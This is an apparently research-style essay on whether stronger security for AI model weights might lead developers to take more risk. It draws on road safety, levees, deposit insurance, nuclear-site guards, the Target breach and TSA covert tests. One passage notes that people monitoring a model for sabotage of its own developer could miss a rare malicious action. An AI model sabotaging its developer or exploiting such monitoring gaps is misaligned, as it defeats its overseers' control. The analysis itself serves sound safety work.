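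During the COVID-19 pandemic, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* tested whether people stand closer to someone who is wearing a mask. It found that they do, but that compensation was "at best partial". The study separates what people do from why they do it. Standing closer to a masked person is compensation whatever the reason, while Wilde's theory also requires that people are trying to return to a preferred level of perceived risk. *Give PrEP a chance*, about drugs that uninfected people take to prevent HIV, questions whether risk compensation is a valid framework and notes that Peltzman's results have since proved wrong. That is a fair point about the history of the idea, but Peltzman's bad estimate for cars doesn't tell us how people respond to a drug.

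Computer users would be a closer comparison with AI developers than cyclists are, but their behaviour is hard to study from ordinary records. Finding more infections on computers with antivirus software would prove little, because an infection may have prompted the user to install it. A convincing study would copy the Munich design by assigning the software at random, telling people they had it, and recording whether they opened more suspicious files. Its subjects would still be ordinary employees rather than the executives who decide which models to train.

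### Hedlund's conditions and a developer's leaders

Results range from no offset to a complete one, and it's tempting to explain each after the fact. The road safety researcher Elvik complained that risk compensation theory can explain any finding, according to Masliah's *Risk Compensation* (2018). In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund made the theory more useful by setting out when to expect compensation. He thought it unlikely if people don't notice the measure, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change, or if someone tightly controls their behaviour.

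A developer's leaders know about their security, since they pay for it. But Hedlund thought compensation especially likely when people get direct feedback, as a taxi driver does from better brakes at every hard stop. Executives learn only from a report that the company has reached a certain security level.

Strict protection for weights slows researchers' daily work, because they need more approvals and can't copy files freely. They may see it mainly as a nuisance, much as some motorcyclists find helmets uncomfortable. Leaders deal with less of this friction. For them, protection mainly removes a worry, which matters only if they were worried about theft and had changed their plans because of it.

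Vrolix lists a related condition from Elvik that seems the most important for AI developers. People are more likely to compensate for a measure if they had already adapted to the risk it reduces. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road speed up once the road is wider. By the same logic, better security should embolden a developer only if fear of theft was already holding it back.

Drivers and AI developers both have a motive to change their behavior. A taxi driver who goes faster gets to the next fare sooner, and a developer that releases a stronger model sooner gets customers and prestige. Both also have control over what they do. A developer's leaders decide what to train, when to release it and how many employees can reach the weights. Hedlund observed that drivers have plenty of freedom despite traffic laws, because the police don't enforce most of them rigorously. AI companies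 would have similar freedom under a security rule if nobody checked whether they followed it.

Three of Hedlund's four conditions therefore seem to hold for a developer's leaders. The doubtful one is whether security affects them enough to change a decision, which may vary between companies and between decisions within a company. Fear of theft might not influence how large a model they train, but might strongly influence whether they put it in a rented data centre abroad.

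Another of Elvik's conditions is that people respond more to measures that prevent accidents, such as anti-lock brakes, than to those that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Defences that keep thieves out are of the first kind, which suggests that weight security is especially likely to lead to compensation. But the evidence for the distinction is mixed. Maheshri and Winston cite their earlier work with Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of both early airbags and anti-lock brakes. Also, the usual explanation for the distinction is that drivers get immediate feedback from brakes and none from airbags, and weight security is more like an airbag in that respect.

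### From drivers to companies

For ordinary road users, the offset is usually well below 100%. For seat belts, deaths outside cars suggest an offset between zero and 40%. The missing benefit inside cars suggests no more than about half, even if compensation explains all of the missing benefit. For bicycle helmets, the offset is probably close to zero. The Munich taxis and Formula One are the main candidates for a full offset, and both involve people who drive fast for a living. The evidence that protection causes net harm is even weaker. Vrolix reports that Calkins and Zlatoper linked belt laws with more total deaths in US states in 1988, but similar comparisons between states misled earlier researchers.

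These percentages don't carry over to AI developers. Drivers risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to keep some of the safety they gain. Executives share the harm from a theft with their users, their country and possibly everyone else. They could therefore offset less of the added security, because they were less cautious to begin with, but they also have less reason to stop if they do start taking more risk.

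Drivers can also compensate for protection only up to a physical limit, because they notice when they drive faster and lose control if they go too fast. A developer that trusts its security can train a model many times more dangerous than its last one without feeling less safe, so riskier behavior could offset much more of the benefit of protection than researchers have measured on roads.

Finally, road studies measure the average response of millions of people, which is what a transport ministry needs. But only a handful of companies build the strongest AI models. If most of them ignored an improvement in security and one used it to justify a far riskier model, the typical response would be zero, yet the harm would depend almost entirely on that one company.

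## How organizations and communities respond to protection

Towns, banks and companies resemble AI developers more closely than drivers do, because in them one group often builds the protection, another decides how much to entrust to it, and a third loses when it fails.

### Building behind the levee

A levee is an embankment that holds back a river or the sea. It stops the frequent small floods, so people build on the land behind it, and the rare flood that gets past it destroys more than it would have before. *Sociohydrology* credits the geographer Gilbert White with first identifying this pattern in the 1940s, when he criticised America's heavy reliance on flood walls. Researchers now call it the levee effect or the safe development paradox. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* gives an example from Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, where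 new levees in 1964 drew many settlers. In 1970 a cyclone pushed water over the levees and about 6,000 people died.

*Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) reports that for nearly three centuries the city designed its defences against the last storm, so each more severe storm brought another failure. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, an expanded levee system doubled the protected area, and suburbs filled it. When Hurricane Katrina broke the floodwalls in 2005, water covered about 80% of the city. Kates and colleagues put the city's losses at $40–50 billion. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) blames federal efforts to make dangerous land safer, which encouraged building there, and local officials who paid too little attention to limiting the damage, even though their own citizens would suffer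 it.

These histories can't show how much of the building the levees caused, because governments also put levees where they expect towns to grow. To address this, *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compares changes in home building in places that gained a levee with changes in places that had none. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%, an effect that shrank over time but lasted for decades.

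That is a large response, but it needn't offset much of the benefit. Suppose an imaginary town has 100 houses and adds two a year. Small floods destroy 1% of its houses in an average year, and once in 200 years a huge flood destroys them all. A levee stops only the small floods.

| The town after 30 years | Houses | Average loss per year | Loss in the huge flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 160 | 2.4 houses | 160 houses |
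| Levee, same rate of building | 160 | 0.8 houses | 160 houses |
| Levee, building 50% faster | 190 | 0.95 houses | 190 houses |

Faster building offsets only about 9% of the levee's benefit. The town would need 480 houses before the levee did net harm. Catastrophes get worse, but average losses still fall substantially, which a study of catastrophes alone will not show.

Real levees have similarly mixed effects. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that the levees in one Mississippi River district prevent $51 million of flood damage a year, yet raise the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. According to Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control*, the levee at Winona, Minnesota, held back damaging floods in 10 of its first 26 years. Insurance Journal's *Flooding Control Costs Are Outweighed by Regional Economic Benefits, Study Finds* (2010) describes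 research by Ezra Boyd, who concluded that the gains from building near water exceed the flood losses. The campaign group Levees.org commissioned that research, and counties with levees may have been richer to start with, but the benefits of development can still justify putting more property at risk.

With model weights, defences at SL2 or SL3 would first stop the criminals who make most of the attempts. The developer would go years without a known theft and train more capable models behind the same defences. Then a state would mount an operation that those defences were never meant to stop, and steal a far more dangerous model than it could have stolen earlier.

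Model theft differs from flooding in two ways, one that raises the risk and one that lowers it. The value of the houses behind a levee doesn't affect the chance of a flood, but a government may well move a model up its list of targets as the model becomes more capable, so a better model increases the chance of theft as well as the harm. Houses also stand for decades and accumulate, while a model loses much of its value once rivals catch up, so a developer's exposure shrinks within a year or two if it stops building more dangerous models.

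Some planners in New Orleans expected the levees to bring new development. Kates and colleagues note that the expected benefits of this development helped to justify the levees after 1965. Some AI developers may likewise buy security so that they can train a stronger model, accepting the added exposure as part of the plan.

### Deposit insurance and the people who stop watching

Deposit insurance repays a bank's customers if the bank fails. It prevents panics in which everyone withdraws money at once, but it also removes the customers' reason to care what the bank does with their savings, so a reckless bank can keep attracting deposits.

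Eight US states set up deposit insurance for the banks they chartered between 1908 and 1917. Federally chartered banks in the same states were not covered, which makes for a good natural experiment. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, found that insured banks took on more risk of insolvency as farm prices rose during the First World War, and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. Insurance had removed a restraint on risk-taking that customers used to impose. When prices fell after the war, the insured systems collapsed with especially high losses.

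Moral hazard and misperception were both at work, in different people. The bankers had reason to gamble even if they understood the risk, because depositors no longer punished them for it. The depositors were mistaken about their protection. In the Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits*, a brief on the same research, Calomiris and Jaremski say that depositors seemingly believed the schemes could protect them, and then lost money when the schemes failed. An honest report on the insurance funds might have sent depositors running to safer banks, but it would have given bankers no new reason for caution unless the depositors acted on it. (The bankers may have been wrong about something else, since they seemed to be betting that high farm prices would last.)

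Federal deposit insurance separates the two causes more cleanly. By 2016 it covered about $7 trillion of deposits with a fund of only $75 billion, according to Calomiris and Jaremski's 2017 policy brief, but taxpayers stand behind the fund. The moral hazard remains even though insured depositors who ignore their bank's riskiness are making no mistake.

Across countries, the effect of deposit insurance on bank stability depends heavily on supervision. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where coverage was generous, where governments had deregulated interest rates and where institutions were weak, but good regulation could largely offset it. A later study by Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt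 and Zhu (2014) found that insurance made banks riskier in the years before the 2008 financial crisis but more stable during it, so a study of only one of those periods would have been misleading.

In AI, partial security could make outsiders, as well as executives, complacent. Investors, large customers and government agencies might press a developer to limit what it stores or to hold back a model, but they may stop if they hear that its weights are secure. The developer could then take more risk without becoming more confident itself, and a study of its executives' beliefs would not detect the change. How much this matters depends on whether outsiders were applying pressure before, and there is little sign that customers press developers about theft of weights.

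### Sagan's extra guards

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) criticizes redundancy, the practice of adding backups so that one failure won't bring down the whole system. Extracts from the paper in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways redundancy can backfire.

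An added part may itself cause a failure that disables everything else, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Sagan's example is a jet engine that explodes and destroys the other engines. He assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing on a flight (unrealistically high, for illustration), and the aircraft could fly on one engine, the chance of losing all power would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Two engines are safest in this example, and Boeing chose two for its 777 after a similar analysis. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because one of them may be an infiltrator. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. For an AI developer, the same danger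 comes from any security tool or administrator with broad access to the systems that hold the weights. The eight independent layers in RAND's SL5 benchmark give much less protection if one administrator's password opens several of them.

Backups can also make people less careful, because each person assumes that somebody else will catch the problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed with its switches apparently installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers get around security that interferes with their work, by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords, a problem that Sagan left out. Researchers in a hurry to finish an experiment on a model would be tempted to do the same.

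Sagan's remaining mechanism, overcompensation, is closest to the worry about AI. His main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster. The night before, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, wanted to delay the launch. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold disabled both rings.

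This is unusually direct evidence that a backup changed a decision, but its meaning is disputed. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually begun to treat warning signs as normal. Sagan replies that neither account explains why the managers didn't ask for more time. All three explanations could be partly right, since a manager under pressure to launch will be glad to hear about a backup. An AI executive who wants to release a model might seize on a security rating in the same way.

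Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that Sagan had shown a possibility without measuring it. In Sagan's illustration of slacking, one guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn showed that the result depends almost entirely on this assumption. If guards act independently, these are the chances that at least one does the job:

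| Effect of each extra guard on every guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% | 0% |
| Falls by 15% of its current value | 75% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Falls by 5% of its current value | 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

No public data showed which row was right. Bunn thought the top row implausible, because experienced people use large forces to guard many sites. He also pointed out that extra guards can make one another more effective, since a site with enough staff can require two people for every sensitive task, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Still, he accepted that rushed hiring can weaken background checks and training. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, likewise found that linked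 failures make a backup less useful than managers assume, but that adding one generally still lowers the chance of failure.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's mechanisms on a computer. Infiltrators made security worse as the guard force grew, and slacking aggravated this. Overcompensation alone did not make security collapse, because managers opened additional risky facilities when they felt safe and ran them less intensively when they didn't, which kept security near an acceptable level. But that stability depends on managers noticing when security drops, which took them about six months in the simulation. An AI developer may never notice a theft, so the reassuring result doesn't apply to model weights.

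Sagan later said that his exchange with Bunn had made them realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats (CISAC, *Insider Threats*, 2017). His argument is best read as a list of problems to check for when a developer adds security, and the Challenger disaster as proof that at least one of them can happen.

### Certificates, cyber insurance and the Target breach

In September 2013 the American retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard. Within three months, thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its shops. According to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate Commerce Committee staff, the thieves got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, moved to the payment systems and installed software that copied card data as customers paid. Target's detection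 system raised several alarms during the attack, but its staff reviewed the activity and decided that it needed no immediate response. Target confirmed the theft only after federal officials contacted the company in December.

The evidence that the certificate made Target complacent is poor. Target had bought its new detection system earlier the same year, at a reported cost of $1.6 million, so it doesn't appear to have been neglecting security in the months before it was certified. Nothing public shows that staff dismissed the alarms because of the certificate, and busy security teams without one dismiss alarms too. The case does show that an organisation can pass an audit and still fail to act on a warning ten weeks later. Anyone outside Target who took the certificate as proof that customers' cards were safe was badly wrong.

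Broader studies of certificates have mixed results, largely because companies choose whether to get one. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was cheap and easy to get, so it appealed to sites that needed to look honest. A stricter scheme run by the Better Business Bureau did not have this problem. By contrast, the British government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are surely more likely to sign up, so the scheme can't explain the whole difference.

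*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) bears more directly on complacency. It studied data breaches at US hospitals and distinguished hospitals that built security into their daily work from those that adopted it mainly for show. Buying more security technology did not reduce breaches on its own, and the technology was less effective when hospitals adopted it for show. This fits security theater better than risk compensation.

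Cyber insurance should produce moral hazard more directly, because it pays part of the cost of a breach. *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* (Shetty, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) showed in a theoretical model that insurance doesn't improve clients' security when insurers can't observe it. Real insurers do ask clients about their security, and *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) found that some adjusted the price according to the client's security measures, while others charged a flat rate. Nobody has shown convincingly that insured companies invest less in security or suffer more breaches because of their insurance. Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies can't show this, because insurers turn away the weakest applicants and the companies most worried about attacks are the most eager to buy insurance.

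The evidence on ransom payments is a little better. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in Dutch cases, but the insured victims who paid gave nearly three times as much as uninsured victims who paid. Insurance may therefore affect how a company handles a breach more than how hard it tries to prevent one.

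### What kept the offset down

Pricing makes risk-takers pay for the risk they add. Since 1993, riskier American banks have paid higher deposit insurance premiums. Burby proposed something similar for floods. The government would insure whole communities instead of individual households, so the officials who permit building on low ground would have to find the money for the insurance. AI developers face no comparable charge for keeping a more dangerous model. An ordinary cyber insurance policy wouldn't impose one, because it covers the developer's own losses and legal liabilities, and most of the harm from stolen weights might fall on people who never had a contract with the developer.

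Inspection seems to have mattered most for banks, where strong institutions could largely cancel the effect of deposit insurance. Nuclear regulators go further and stage mock attacks to test the guards. Bunn considered these tests enormously valuable even though the guards know when they will happen, and wanted regulators to use them to measure whether extra guards help. A developer can test its defences the same way, but outsiders learn little if the developer chooses the testers and keeps the results private.

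Zoning limits how much people can build behind a levee, however safe they believe it is. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, used about 70 years of US land records and found that building sped up more behind new levees than in the surrounding counties. This levee effect weakened and gradually reversed over the decades, which they attribute to better regulation. They couldn't separate the effect of the laws from that of other changes, but the reversal is encouraging evidence that the levee effect isn't inevitable.

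Rules that apply only inside a sharp boundary give people a reason to build just outside it. US flood rules apply inside the area that has a 1% chance of flooding each year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* found that 24% of all developed land lies within 250 metres outside that line, where the rules don't apply but the land may still flood. If AI rules required strong security only above some level of capability, developers would have a similar reason to build models just below that level. A minimum standard can also become the target. Katrina's damage threatened to make communities around New Orleans ineligible for federal flood insurance, and E&E News' *Shrinking post-Katrina levees need $1B in upgrades* reports that Congress told the army's engineers to restore protection against a 1-in-100-year flood quickly. Before the work was finished, Claims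 Journal (2009) reported that the new defences were expected to spur building on the city's largely undeveloped West Bank.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to zoning is a frontier safety framework, in which a developer says what protection it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with dangerous capabilities. But a developer writes its own framework and can revise it, whereas a town usually can't redraw the flood map when it wants to build.

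Liability is the weakest of these limits for AI. Target's data breach had cost it $291 million by early 2016, and it expected insurers to cover only $90 million. It faced those costs because banks could trace the stolen cards and customers could sue. The victims of an attack carried out with stolen weights would have to discover that the attacker used an AI model, work out whose model it was and prove that poor security allowed the theft. The US government faces even less liability for its levees, because the Flood Control Act of 1928 shields it from claims for flood damage.

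## Covert tests of airport and nuclear-site security

An organisation can test its security by sending people to try to get past it without warning the guards. American airports and nuclear sites have done this for decades, and enough results are public to compare how well the defences worked with how well people thought they worked.

### Security theater

According to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), he defined it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". By 2009, he reserved the term for measures that do nothing to improve security, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Security Theater*. A checkpoint that catches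 one gun in five could be theater under the 2007 definition but not under the 2009 one.

In the 2007 essay, Schneier also conceded that security theater can help people who are more afraid than they should be. He gave the example of the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborns to prevent abduction. A baby's chance of being abducted was about 1 in 375,000, while its chance of dying in infancy was 1 in 145. The tags could hardly reduce such a small risk, but they calmed parents whose baby was out of sight. For the same reason, he thought it was probably right to post National Guard troops with unloaded guns in airports after September 2001.

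Security theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, adds that it can backfire later, because people may still feel safe after the threat has grown. By this reasoning, a measure that merely reassures officials about model weights would help only if they were too worried about theft. RAND warned that its own threat estimates were probably too low, which suggests that they aren't. Attackers are also improving, so a measure that gives officials the right amount of confidence today could soon give them too much.

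### The airport results

In June 2015, ABC News published a test result that the government had meant to keep secret. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that testers posing as passengers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department. One set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

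Seventy attempts is a small sample, but the results were so lopsided that the true failure rate for tests of this kind was very probably between 88% and 99%. The inspector general, John Roth, told senators that the tests covered eight airports and that equipment, procedures and staff had all failed (50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*). Officials would not tell ABC exactly when the tests took place.

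The TSA already knew about the problem. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Roth told a House subcommittee the agency's internal tests had produced similar results. The mistaken belief was therefore mostly the public's, and DHS officials encouraged it by insisting after the leak that airport security was strong. This looks more like officials overstating airport security than like the agency becoming complacent because of it.

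DHS reassigned the TSA's acting head, as Schneier noted in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015). The TSA opened a training academy for screeners and changed some procedures. In November 2017, Kerley and Cook asked a source whether the failure rate in a new round of tests was 80%, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). CBS put the rate at more than 70%, according to Fox News' *TSA agents routinely fail to spot threats, federal investigation finds*.

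Kerley and Cook's source called the fall from 96% to 80% an improvement. If the testers again made about 70 attempts, the fall would be too large to be due to chance, but DHS did not publish the number of attempts. It also did not say whether the testers hid the same items in the same places, so the second round may have been easier.

The TSA was slow to fix the weaknesses that tests exposed. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a new repair process since 2015. By September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them, and it sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. The public report omits the detection rates because DHS classifies them.

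### What a failure rate leaves out

Defenders of the TSA argue that covert testers have an unfair advantage, but that defence doesn't fit the 2015 and 2017 tests. In 2013, the agency's head, John Pistole, told Congress that its testers were "super terrorists" who knew its procedures and could hide things better than any real terrorist. Roth said that the 2015 testers had no specialised background or training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. A source said that the 2017 testers were secretaries and administrative workers, according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*.

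The testers' skill would matter just as much in a test of an AI developer. If an elite team manages to copy the weights, they may still be safe from ordinary criminals, but almost anyone could steal them if two office workers can.

A better reply is that the checkpoint is only one layer of security. Suppose it misses 80% of attackers, while intelligence work and locked cockpit doors each stop half of those they face. If the layers fail independently, only 20% of attackers get past all three. A covert test can't measure some of these layers, since an auditor with a fake bomb has no terrorist contacts for an intelligence agency to notice. But the argument works only if the other layers exist and don't share a weakness, and Roth's testers found "layers of security simply missing". For model weights, a useful test result would include how far the testers got, because breaking into a developer's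 office network is much easier than copying a file from an isolated one.

Failure rates also don't measure deterrence. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, pointed out to Rahmanan that hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government began screening all passengers. The drop can't be credited to screening alone, because the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers. Still, it suggests that even crude screening can deter hijackers. Price also warned against judging today's checkpoints by old tests, since equipment and procedures have changed.

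Deterrence probably does less to protect model weights than airports. A hijacker caught at a checkpoint goes to prison, but a government hacker working from abroad can usually try again soon.

### Shoes back on

In July 2025, DHS Secretary Kristi Noem ended the rule that passengers must take off their shoes for screening. She said new technology and "multi layers of screening" made the change possible (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025). In August, the inspector general sent her an urgent warning based on covert tests. These reportedly found that some TSA body scanners "can't scan shoes", according to a press release from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*.

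DHS restricted a key finding by its inspector general to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The inspector general issued the full classified report in November 2025, and no failure rate from it has become public. In March 2026, his recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved". DHS and the TSA called the report misleading, cited more than 1,000 tests of their own, and said that they had carried out every recommendation (IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*). The inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence that they had. The policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on was still in force when Duckworth demanded its withdrawal in April.

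This case fits complacency fairly closely. Officials dropped a precaution, saying they trusted other layers of security, and a test then found a gap in those layers. But the stated reason may not have been the real one. Passengers hated the rule, and DHS also wanted shorter queues, as WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026) reports. Mistaken trust in the other layers also doesn't easily explain why Noem kept the policy after the August warning. And the precaution may have been of little value anyway. Schneier told Rahmanan that taking off shoes is one of many airport measures that don't make anyone safer.

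### Why people miss what they rarely see

Screeners can miss weapons simply because weapons are rare, whether or not the screeners feel protected. Psychologists call this tendency to overlook rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in artificial images of baggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did.

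Trained radiologists and TSA officers are also prone to missing targets that rarely appear (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Dangerous items turn up in well under 1% of real airport bags (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). In a game, players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

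People miss rare targets partly because they respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that misses fall sharply if they can go back and correct their responses. Wolfe's team later tried seven other remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). AI developers may face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists internal monitoring among the company's safeguards against sabotage by its own models, and anyone who reviews a model's actions could overlook a malicious one if almost all the others are harmless.

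Partial security could make this worse. At the 2005 miss rates, a team checking 1,000 images would overlook 35 of 500 targets when half the images contain one, and three of ten when 1% do. Far fewer targets get past the team in the second case, but each has a 30% chance of doing so instead of 7%. If a developer's outer defences stop ordinary criminals, the staff who watch for intruders will rarely see a real one, and may be more likely to miss the state hackers who remain. This could happen even if nobody at the company feels safer. Frequent test intrusions might keep the staff in practice, much as the bursts of targets did in the experiments.

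### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the outside of the building that holds the uranium. This was a real intrusion rather than a test, and it exposed more weaknesses in the site's security than official assessments had.

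Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the site, had rated its security highly, but the agency relied on quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. A separate review in May 2012 found that the systems in place had a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarms.

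When the alarms went off, one guard checked the area with a type of camera that the rules didn't allow for this purpose, but missed the protesters, who were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. A fixed camera covering the spot where they broke in had been out of service for about six months. False alarms were also routine, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a group that monitors government.

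The inspector general concluded that confidence in Y-12's security was "unjustified" and "may have led to a sense of complacency". That is a cautious judgement made after the event, but the report also describes three decisions that help to show what went wrong:

- **Patrols.** After the NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less security money, the guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside the site and reduced others. NNSA officials said that the cuts were mainly possible because the site's footprint had changed and its technology had improved.
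- **A missing barrier.** The NNSA had cancelled a barrier that would have slowed intruders near the uranium building. One official defended this by pointing to the building's other security features, while others blamed the budget.
- **Repairs.** Managers diverted maintenance workers to an $85 million programme of security improvements, and repairs to existing equipment fell behind.

The first two look like risk compensation, although tight budgets could explain both. Overconfidence isn't needed to explain the third, because installing new protection left fewer people to maintain the old. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its best security engineers spent a year moving the weights to an isolated network and nobody repaired the alarms on the current one.

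The break-in doesn't show that thieves could have reached the uranium, because the three protesters never got inside the building or faced the defences that thieves would have had to defeat.

### When the guards know about the test

In January 2004, long before the break-in, the inspector general reported that two guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before one of Y-12's own tests, which may have compromised the results. Investigators also heard about improper conduct in tests going back to the mid-1980s.

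The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that a month after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test in a guard's patrol vehicle, and officials had to rewrite the test. The investigators found no evidence that the contractor had tried to cheat, but they doubted the credibility of some witnesses (Huotari 2012, *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating, but questions testimony*).

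TSA officials revealed the testers' methods and a description of one tester during covert tests of airport access controls in 2006, according to Defense Daily. GAO later found that the TSA could not ensure the quality of tests run by its own staff at airports.

Staff who are tipped off about a covert test can pass when they would otherwise have failed, but a tip-off hardly ever causes a failure. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of good security than a failure is of bad security, especially when the organisation runs the test itself. A compromised test may also create the overconfidence it was meant to correct.

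### Testing AI developers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes bug bounties and other adversarial testing of the filters that block dangerous requests, and it lists notable security controls for the company's model weights. Neither this information nor the outside reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 include a count of how often testers reached the weights. A result comparable to the airport figures would give the number of attempts, the class of attacker the testers imitated, how far they got, and how long it took anyone to notice.

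A developer has good reason to keep the details of any covert tests secret, because they would help a thief. The best-known airport figures became public only because someone leaked them. So a developer's silence is poor evidence that it runs no such tests or does badly in them.

Even a leaked failure rate of 95% would show only that the defences were worse than people had believed, not that anyone had trained a more dangerous model or cancelled a theft drill because they had overestimated the defences. Showing that would require a record of the decision and the reasons for it, like the records from Y-12 and the shoe policy, and some evidence that the stated reasons were the real ones.

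Repeated tests could provide more direct evidence about detection. If a developer's staff took longer to notice the same covert intrusion after the company strengthened its outer defences, better protection might have made them less vigilant. But they might also have been slower because they had seen fewer real intrusions, so the developer would need to keep the number of practice intrusions constant to distinguish between these explanations.

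## Historical cases in which trust in secrecy hid a compromise

Unlike covert testers, who report what they got away with, spies and codebreakers try to hide their successes. If a state copied a developer's weights, the developer might have to infer the theft from indirect signs, such as a rival's sudden progress. Governments and companies have faced this problem before, and often someone suspected a compromise, with good reason, long before those in charge acted.

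### Dönitz and Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. Admiral Karl Dönitz used it to direct his submarines against Allied convoys in the Atlantic. Polish mathematicians had broken the army's version before the war, and the British and Americans later read the navy's messages.

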